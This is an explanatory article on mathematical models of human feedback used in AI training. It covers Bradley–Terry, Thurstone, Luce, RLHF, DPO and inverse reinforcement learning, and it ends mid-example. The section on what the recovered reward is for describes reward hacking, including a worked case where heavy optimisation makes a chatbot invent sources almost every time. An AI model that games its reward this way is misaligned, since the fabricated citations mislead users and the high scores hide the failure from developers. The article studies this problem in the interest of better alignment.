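# Mathematical models of human and AI feedback in AI alignment

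## What a feedback model is and why training needs one

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgement. People compare two answers, score an answer or write one, and a training program adjusts the system towards whatever they favoured. To do this, the program needs a feedback model, which is a formula for the probability of each piece of feedback given what the person values. Statisticians, economists and psychologists used such formulas long before chatbots existed, and the formulas rest on different assumptions about how people choose.

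In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote in tidy rhymes, and the other wrote a looser poem that played on the fish's three-second memory. A program can check an answer to who is president of the United States, but there is no answer key for goldfish poems, so a person has to pick the better one. If the rater clicks on poem A, the click records only that A was preferred, while the program that updates the chatbot needs a number for how much better A is than B.

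Suppose four raters see the pair and three of them choose A. A common feedback model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) equal to the difference between the two rewards. With odds of three to one, A's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.10. But perhaps raters click without reading one time in five, and those clicks split evenly. Raters who do read must then choose A about 81% of the time to produce the same odds, and the gap between the rewards grows to 1.47. The four choices alone cannot show which formula is right.

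### Running the formula backwards

A reward, which economists call utility, is a number that measures how good an option or outcome is for a person. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation, so a chatbot is a policy. The feedback model connects the rater's reward to the rater's behaviour by giving $P(f \mid r)$, the probability of feedback $f$ from someone whose reward function is $r$.

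The formula runs from values to behaviour, and training has to go the other way. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed feedback most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_i \log P(f_i \mid r)$$

The alternative is to keep every candidate reward function in play and update a probability for each by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid f) \propto P(f \mid r)\,P(r)$$

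Suppose there are only two candidates for the goldfish poems, one with A better by 1 and one with B better by 1, and they start out equally likely. Under Bradley–Terry, a single click on A raises the probability of the first candidate to 73%, and three clicks out of three raise it to 95%. If the gap can be any size and all the raters choose A, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens. A prior over rewards keeps the estimate finite.

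Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable. Researchers therefore approximate it, or instead use maximum likelihood to fit a parameterized reward function, in recent work a neural network.

### Comparisons, ratings and demonstrations

Most feedback is a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two options; a rating, in which the person scores one option; or a demonstration, in which the person does the task. Jeon and colleagues showed that a surprisingly wide range of such behaviour can be modelled in the same way. The modeller lists the options the person could have chosen, maps each option to something that has a reward, and treats the feedback as an approximately rational choice from the list.

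For a comparison, the list of options is on the screen. For a demonstration, the list is implicit and includes every course of action the person might have shown. For a rating, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) takes the list to be the scores on the scale. The same approach even covers someone who switches a robot off in alarm. That person could have done nothing, so the act amounts to a comparison between the robot stopping there and the robot carrying on. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still builds on this framework for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. The framework's weakness, which Jeon and colleagues point out themselves, is the implicit list. Nobody observes what else the demonstrator had in mind, and a wrong guess about it can make the estimate of the reward worse.

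Chatbot developers rely mostly on comparisons between answers. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Interfaces for collecting comparisons vary, and an early one for Anthropic's Claude models had an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But according to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards how strongly the rater preferred the chosen one.

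The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on good example answers, which gives a reference policy. They collect comparisons between its answers and fit a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of any answer, by maximum likelihood. Then they train the policy to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference:

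$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Training needs a feedback model because nobody knows how to write the reward by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) quotes an early RLHF paper on how hard it is to specify a reward even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

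Two variations on this training still need a feedback model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its loss function is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy. If developers replace the rater with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores the outputs, the program needs a formula for how the judge's labels relate to what people value.

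### Choices with later consequences

A model of feedback on a chatbot's answer can often treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as one action. Demonstrations are harder to model because people choose actions partly for their later effects. The standard framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the state that follows. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay.

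The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from state $s$ onwards under a given policy. The action value adds up what one action brings now and later:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A manager maintains a bus engine whose mileage is either low or high. Running a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period and leaves it at high mileage half the time. Running a high-mileage engine earns 0.2. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to replace the engine at high mileage, because replacing it has an action value of 4.31 and keeping it has an action value of 4.08.

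If an observer took each choice as a sign of immediate reward, they would conclude that the manager likes paying for engines. A feedback model for demonstrations therefore has to use $Q$ where a model for comparisons of answers can use $r$, and using $Q$ requires assumptions about what the person expects to happen next.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong reward

A reward function is identified if unlimited data would single it out, given the feedback model. Under Bradley–Terry it is not identified, because the probability of a click depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of both goldfish poems does not change the probability of any click.

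This is harmless for a single prompt, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change, but it can do damage in a sequence of decisions. Rawat took the engine's rewards, computed the policy that RLHF-style training would produce in each state, and inferred the rewards from that policy. At low mileage, the true rewards of keeping and replacing are 1 and −0.5, and the recovered ones are 0.24 and −1.26. The gap is still 1.5, but both rewards are 0.76 lower. At high mileage, both are 0.10 higher. When the recovered rewards are used in the maintenance problem, the best plan is never to replace an engine. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that economists deal with this by fixing some rewards in advance, such as that of one reference action in each state.

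Misspecification is a different problem, in which the assumed feedback model differs from how people actually produced the feedback. If raters click at random one time in five but the program assumes they always read before choosing, it will estimate the goldfish gap at 1.10 when the true value is 1.47. Adding more raters would reduce the uncertainty around 1.10 without correcting the error.

The model can also be wrong about what people care about. Rawat simulated a worker who values both pay and amenities such as a short commute, and who compares pairs of possible careers. From 25 comparisons, an estimator with the right form of utility found a job-search policy worth 99.9% of the best possible. An estimator that treated all jobs as equally pleasant stayed at 91%, even with 5,000 comparisons. A neural network that assumed no form for utility also reached 99.9%, but it needed the 5,000 comparisons.

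That result somewhat overstates how well flexible models perform. The simulation generated its comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry formula that the network assumed, so it didn't test the network under a wrong assumption about how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans raise the general concern that machine learning is good at predicting the signals it observes but less helpful for determining whether it has correctly inferred the hidden quantities behind them.

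### Different names for the same things

Several fields arrived at this mathematics separately and kept their own words for it.

| What it is | Machine learning | Economics | Psychology and cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good an option is for the person | reward | utility, payoff | latent value, subjective value |
| The rule that leads from values to behaviour | likelihood, planner | choice rule, choice probability | choice rule, planning model |
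| The rule for acting in each situation | policy | decision rule | strategy |
| The worth of an action, later effects included | action value ($Q$) | choice-specific value | expected value |
| Working back from behaviour to values | inverse reinforcement learning, reward modelling | structural estimation | inverse planning |

Some familiar words can confuse readers because their meanings vary between fields. In economics, a policy is usually a tax or a subsidy and an agent is a person or a firm, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent is the algorithm. "Value" can mean a forecast of future reward or a moral principle, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two. Economists also tend to write the discount factor as $\beta$, while in feedback models $\beta$ usually measures how reliably a person picks the better option.

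### What the recovered reward is for

Researchers in different fields also have different reasons for inferring what people want from what they do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists typical users in economics: a labour economist studying how workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst predicting responses to a new offer, and a health economist measuring how doctors trade risk against benefit. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. The study estimated what car owners want, then simulated other tax rates. It found that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. Cognitive scientists use inverse planning to explain how people infer each other's beliefs and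 desires from their actions.

The division is not strict. Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to choose the routes it recommends, and the Danish study was also meant to inform decisions. But the Danish study compared a limited range of tax rates, whereas RLHF searches an enormous space of possible answers for those that the reward model scores highest. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats RLHF as an exponential tilt of the original distribution. In the idealised case, the trained policy gives each answer its old probability times $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Gans shows that RLHF can amplify errors in the learned reward.

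Training with a reward model can go wrong quickly. Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, 49% are dull, with a true reward of 0, and 1% cite sources that do not exist, with a true reward of −1. The raters did not check the sources and were impressed, so the reward model gives the answers with fake sources a reward of 3. It scores all the other answers correctly.

| Penalty weight λ | Answers with invented sources | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
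|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

This reward model would work for a psychologist who wanted to predict ratings of the untrained chatbot, since the raters did like the invented sources. An economist who used it to estimate how well the chatbot serves people would be off by 0.04. A developer who trains the chatbot against it gets a better chatbot if the training is light, but heavy training produces one that invents sources almost every time.

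Real systems show the same pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model used as the ground truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the effect persists across training methods and model sizes. The effect is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so selecting the highest-scoring ones does no harm. If the reward model had overrated all of the chatbot's answers by four points, instead of only the 1% with invented sources, training would have gone the same way as with correct scores.

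## People as noisy choosers with a stable value for each option

The Bradley–Terry formula in the goldfish example belongs to a family that economists call random utility models. In these models, each option has a fixed value for the person. Each time the person chooses, random noise temporarily raises or lowers each value, and the person picks the option that comes out highest. This explains how a rater can pick poem A on Monday and poem B on Friday without any change of taste.

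The Bradley–Terry loss is still the usual way to train a reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a replacement, but describes the loss as a standard component of reward models that output a single score.

### Four origins

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent: an observer who compares the same two specimens many times will not always favour the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common level, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For two specimens with scale values $S_1$ and $S_2$,

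$$S_1 - S_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two fluctuations, $\rho$ is their correlation, and $z_{12}$ is the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations. Comparisons alone cannot determine this many unknowns, so Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all fluctuations are independent and equally large. Measured in units of their shared standard deviation, the difference in value is then $S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,z_{12}$. For example, if 73% of judgements favour specimen 1, its value is 0.87 standard deviations higher.

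In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry modelled experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. They gave each item a positive number $v$ and set the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $v_i/(v_i+v_j)$. If $v$ is the exponential of the reward, this is the formula from the goldfish example. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* cites both them and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had used the same formula for chess players in 1929. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application.

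The psychologist Duncan Luce did without hidden impressions. His choice axiom of 1959 is a condition on choices that anyone can observe. Take a long list of options $T$ and a shorter list $S$ inside it. Then

$$P_T(i) = P_T(S)\,P_S(i)$$

Suppose a short list contains option $i$ and is part of a longer list. Under Luce's choice axiom, the chance of picking $i$ from the long list is the chance of picking something on the short list, times the chance of picking $i$ when only the short list is on offer. Luce proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a number $v_i$ and people choose it with probability $v_i$ divided by the sum of all the $v$'s on the list. When the data contain only choices between pairs, the classical argument relies on a product rule, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. Under this rule, the chance of choosing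 A over B, times the chance of choosing B over C, times the chance of choosing C over A, equals the product of the chances of the three opposite choices.

The economist Daniel McFadden studied choices such as whether to commute by car or by bus. As he recalls in Access Magazine, he reasoned that costs and other attributes determine the point at which a person switches, so the spread of tastes in a population gives each option a probability of being chosen. He drew on Thurstone and Luce and made utility a function of measurable attributes, which let him forecast choices nobody had yet faced. According to the Nobel Prize's page on him, *Daniel L. McFadden*, his work helped predict how many people would use public transport. A reward model likewise calculates utility from the text of an answer, as McFadden's models did from fares and travel times.

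*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes another derivation, which proves that Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of pairwise comparisons under plausible constraints and an explicit measure of simplicity. Economists have also derived the formula from the assumption that paying attention takes effort. These derivations don't prove that people choose this way, but because there are several, an objection to one is not enough to reject the formula.

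### From Gumbel noise to the logistic formula

Thurstone's model gives exactly Luce's formula if the noise in people's impressions follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. The Gumbel distribution arises as a limit for the largest of many random draws, and a standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

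The proof turns the choice into a race. Write $v_i = e^{r_i}$. A Gumbel draw is the same thing as $-\log Y_i$, where $Y_i$ is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution. The person picks the option with the highest value of

$$r_i - \log Y_i = \log(v_i / Y_i)$$

which is the option with the lowest $Y_i/v_i$. Now $Y_i/v_i$ is the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at rate $v_i$, so the person picks whichever option's alarm rings first. To find the chance that this is option $i$, add up over every moment $t$ the chance that alarm $i$ rings then while all the others are still silent:

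$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-v_j t}\,dt = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With two options, this simplifies to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. The log odds of the choice are $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Yellott offers a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk. If the table instead held several identical cups of each drink, with the same number of each, the chance that the person picks coffee should stay the same. If each option's noise is independent and has the same distribution, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Yellott also proved that choices between two options can't identify the noise distribution, because other distributions give exactly the same formula for pairs. Identifying the Gumbel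 requires choices among three options.

The race extends to rankings. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so once the first alarm has rung, the remaining ones are in a fresh race for second place. Multiplying the stages together gives the Plackett–Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, present as the generalisation of Bradley–Terry to several answers:

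$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

### Three answers, worked through

Let answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 2.72 | 1 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 2.72 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 7.39 | 2 |

The odds of choosing A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so the log odds add. A rater who sees all three answers at once chooses A with probability 67%, B with probability 24% and C with probability 9%. The most likely ranking, A then B then C, has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%, where 0.73 is the probability of choosing B over C. The reverse ranking has a probability of about 2%.

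The addition rule is a large part of the case for the model because it could easily be false. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the model must reproduce all 45 choice frequencies from nine gaps in reward. Thurstone valued this feature of his own law. In *The Measurement of Value*, he calls its unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but points out that the law still provides formal checks of internal consistency.

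The exact shape of the noise has little effect on predictions for pairs. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry, which uses logistic noise, then predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time, while Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise, predicts 89%. A model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which a fluctuating level of excitation has to exceed an option's threshold, predicts 86%. Yellott notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well. The logistic model is more practical when the list is long because it needs no numerical integration. For a fixed set of answers, its log-likelihood is also concave in the rewards, so a fitting program cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one.

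As with the goldfish poems, the zero point of these rewards is a convention. So is their scale, because stretching the rewards and the noise together changes nothing. Boltzmann choice makes this visible with its rationality parameter $\beta$:

$$P(i) \propto e^{\beta r_i}$$

Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same choice probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta$ to 1, as is done in reward models, measures reward in units of noise, so that when two options differ by 1, people always have a 73% chance of choosing the one with the higher reward. Thurstone similarly took one specimen as the origin and its fluctuation as the unit.

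Under these conventions, a reward of 2 means only that an answer ranks above one with a reward of 1, not that it is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that this makes it hard to set a threshold for acceptable answers. The scale also affects training. The ideal trained policy depends on $\hat r/\lambda$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

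### Fitting the reward model

To fit a reward model, developers collect triples of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the rater chose and the answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The reward network is trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood of raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31 when a rater chooses A and 1.31 when a rater chooses B. Each choice of A contributes a gradient of size 0.27 that widens the gap between the two rewards, and each choice of B contributes one of size 0.73 that narrows it. These contributions cancel when raters choose A 73% of the time.

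The network usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers often shift the rewards to average zero for each prompt, which sets the arbitrary zero point.

### How direct preference optimisation drops the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same goal as RLHF. The policy that best meets this goal is the exponential tilt of the reference policy:

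$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to 1. Nobody can compute it for a chatbot, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

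Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

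Suppose the reference policy produces the three answers A, B and C 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 1. The best policy then produces them 34%, 38% and 28% of the time. The logarithms of the ratios between new and old probabilities are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77, which are the rewards 2, 1 and 0 minus $\log Z(x)$, or 0.77. The ratios therefore determine the rewards, except for the zero point, which was arbitrary anyway.

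DPO removes a network and a training stage but keeps the same assumption about people. The cancellation works because the choice probability depends only on the difference in reward, and the logistic function in the loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model with different parameters. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as conventional RLHF on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue.

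DPO also inherits maximum likelihood's problem with unanimous raters. The gap in reward keeps growing, so the policy drifts without limit from the reference, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimisation, that replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin.

### Red buses, blue buses and near-duplicate answers

Luce's axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the worked example, people favour A over B by 2.72 to 1 whether or not C is available.

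*Models with Multiple Choices* attributes the classic objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to McFadden in 1974. In his example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for the paint. The odds between car and red bus were even, so under IIA they must stay even, and since the two buses are equally attractive, the formula predicts a third of commuters for each option. This means a sixth of the town would stop driving. In reality, half would still drive and the bus passengers would split between the two buses. The formula goes wrong because it gives each bus its own independent noise, when someone who likes one bus today will like the other as well. Rodríguez remarks that whether other alternatives are irrelevant depends very much on the nature of the choices. Economists often handle the buses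 with a nested logit model, which lets similar options share part of their noise.

A chatbot can word the same reply in countless ways, so its possible answers include many near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine that 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, and that raters choose from lists with two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The 60% split evenly between the two popular answers, so each gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular answer wins with 40%. A logit model fitted to these choices gives the unpopular answer the higher reward, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If the raters had seen one answer of each kind, the model would have given the popular one the higher reward, by about 0.41.

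Xu and colleagues then tested this with a real reward model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 mostly gave a short "no", and GPT-4 added background. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that made it choose the informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training query had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, because it favoured the short answers. The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, so the size of the effect may differ on other data, but its direction follows from the arithmetic.

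Developers who stick to pairs largely avoid the problem, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but not completely. Some training methods treat the policy's probability of an answer as the exponential of that answer's reward. Xu and colleagues show that if 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to one with 100, such a method expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time, because each wording of the unpopular idea gets its own share of the probability. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect a bias towards length. Pooling people who disagree can cause a related reversal in ordinary RLHF. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the trained policy chose the majority's favourite of two answers, but switched to the other one when the data included a third.

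### Tversky's evidence against stable values

A random utility model with shared noise can solve the bus problem. However, the psychologist Amos Tversky produced evidence that challenges random utility itself.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. The gambles ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. A spinner with a shaded sector showed the chances, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Most of the students tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the range, where the difference in chances was obvious. Their choices therefore formed a cycle.

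No set of rewards can produce this pattern. If someone prefers each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at each of four steps. Under Bradley–Terry, these odds multiply to about 5 to 1, so the person should choose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 one 84% of the time, but the students chose the \$4.00 gamble more often. Raheja and Pochhi explain cycles in preferences between chatbot answers in the same way: different attributes dominate different comparisons.

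Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, showed that the set of options can change what people want. They offered people \$6 in cash or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share who chose the elegant pen rose to 46%. This is a bigger problem for the theory than the blue bus example, because in any random utility model with fixed values, adding an option cannot raise another option's share, whatever the shape of the noise.

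Defenders of the standard model can reasonably reply that Tversky chose gambles designed to produce cycles and, after screening 18 students, kept eight who had shown signs of the pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also pointed out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person whose ranking varies between occasions can choose A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time, even if every ranking is consistent. A model of this kind fitted most of the data they examined. It keeps preferences transitive on each occasion, but it drops the single stable value that a reward model is trained to estimate.

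Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model have a more practical answer to context effects. Raters usually see two answers, so there is no third to act as a decoy. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can give the same answer different rewards in different conversations. Most importantly, training requires a number for each answer, and a formula with one number per answer is about the simplest way to provide it. On this view, Bradley–Terry is a tractable approximation, and its failure to fit a few circular choices is acceptable. Thurstone would probably have agreed, since he called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". The defence is strong for pairs of ordinary answers to the same prompt, but much weaker for long lists and for answers that trade one quality against another, such as a thorough answer and a quick one.

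### The assumptions that other models change

The standard model relies mainly on five assumptions. First, a single number, the reward, captures everything that matters about an answer. Second, preferences are transitive, so if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they will usually choose A over C. Third, the noise is equally large for every comparison. Fourth, apart from this noise, only the options' rewards affect the choice. Fifth, all the feedback comes from one person, or from people who can be treated as one person.

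Thurstone doubted that the noise is constant. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he considered three specimens, A, B and C, whose perceived values fluctuate by different amounts, with each fluctuating one and a half times as much as the one before. Observers judge B better than A 71% of the time, and C better than B equally often. Bradley–Terry would therefore make the two gaps equal, but on Thurstone's scale the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Similarly, a person rating chatbot responses may be far more consistent when comparing two short poems than two long legal analyses. Under a model with constant noise, that inconsistency would imply that the analyses differ little in quality. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) relaxes a related assumption by leaving the shape of the noise unknown, but its model still uses the same shape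 for every pair.

From the start, Thurstone's law was ideally meant for one observer who judges each possible pair several hundred times, as he explained in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. Chatbot developers instead pool a few judgements from each of many raters. Thurstone allowed for pooling judgements across people in Case II of his law, where each member of a group judges each pair once. He thought this was safe as long as no unusual prejudice about some feature of the items being compared divided the group.

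## Demonstrations as noisy choices of actions

Someone who demonstrates a task makes a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next, whereas a rater who compares two poems makes only one. The noisy-choice models still apply if action values $Q$ replace immediate rewards. The main forms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, differ in whether they assume the person expects to choose perfectly later on or allows for more noise in their later choices.

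### A demonstrator who makes no mistakes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. If the person takes action $a^*$ in state $s$, no other action there can have a higher value, so $Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a)$ for every $a$. When the reward depends only on the state, it is the same for all actions and cancels, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. What remains is a comparison of where the actions lead:

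$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Many reward functions satisfy all these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore used linear programming to find the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed and distance from other cars. If a machine's driving has the same expected total of every feature as the expert's, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so the machine can do as well as the expert even if nobody learns the weights.

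Copying an expert's actions is simpler than recovering the expert's reward, but copied behaviour can fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine with a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two legs, a robot trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one that used a recovered reward developed a crawling gait.

Under Ng and Russell's assumption, a single mistake by the demonstrator can rule out the true reward. If a commuter who cares only about time takes the slower of two streets once, the inequalities exclude every reward function that penalizes travel time.

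### Two noisy models of one commute

Suppose a commuter can drive to work on the motorway or through the old town. The motorway takes 30 minutes. The town road reaches a square after 10 minutes, and there the commuter picks one of two streets, each taking another 20 minutes. If every 10 minutes of driving has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, all three paths have a total reward of −3.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, combines Boltzmann choice with the action values $Q^*$ of a perfect planner:

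$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Both first moves have a $Q^*$ of −3, so the commuter takes the motorway half the time and each town path a quarter of the time. The model treats this randomness as error: the commuter may make a mistake at the first junction, but values the options there as if no later mistakes were possible. The method then applies Bayes' rule to the candidate reward functions.

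Maximum-entropy IRL allows for noise at every step. Its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

and the action probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum. For very large $\beta$, it nearly equals the value of the best action, and the model reduces to Ng and Russell's perfect demonstrator. With $\beta = 1$, the value of the square is $\log(e^{-2} + e^{-2})$, or −1.31, which is higher than the value of either street, −2. Driving into town then has a value of −2.31 and taking the motorway has a value of −3, so the commuter drives into town two-thirds of the time.

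Now let roadworks add 10 minutes to the second street.

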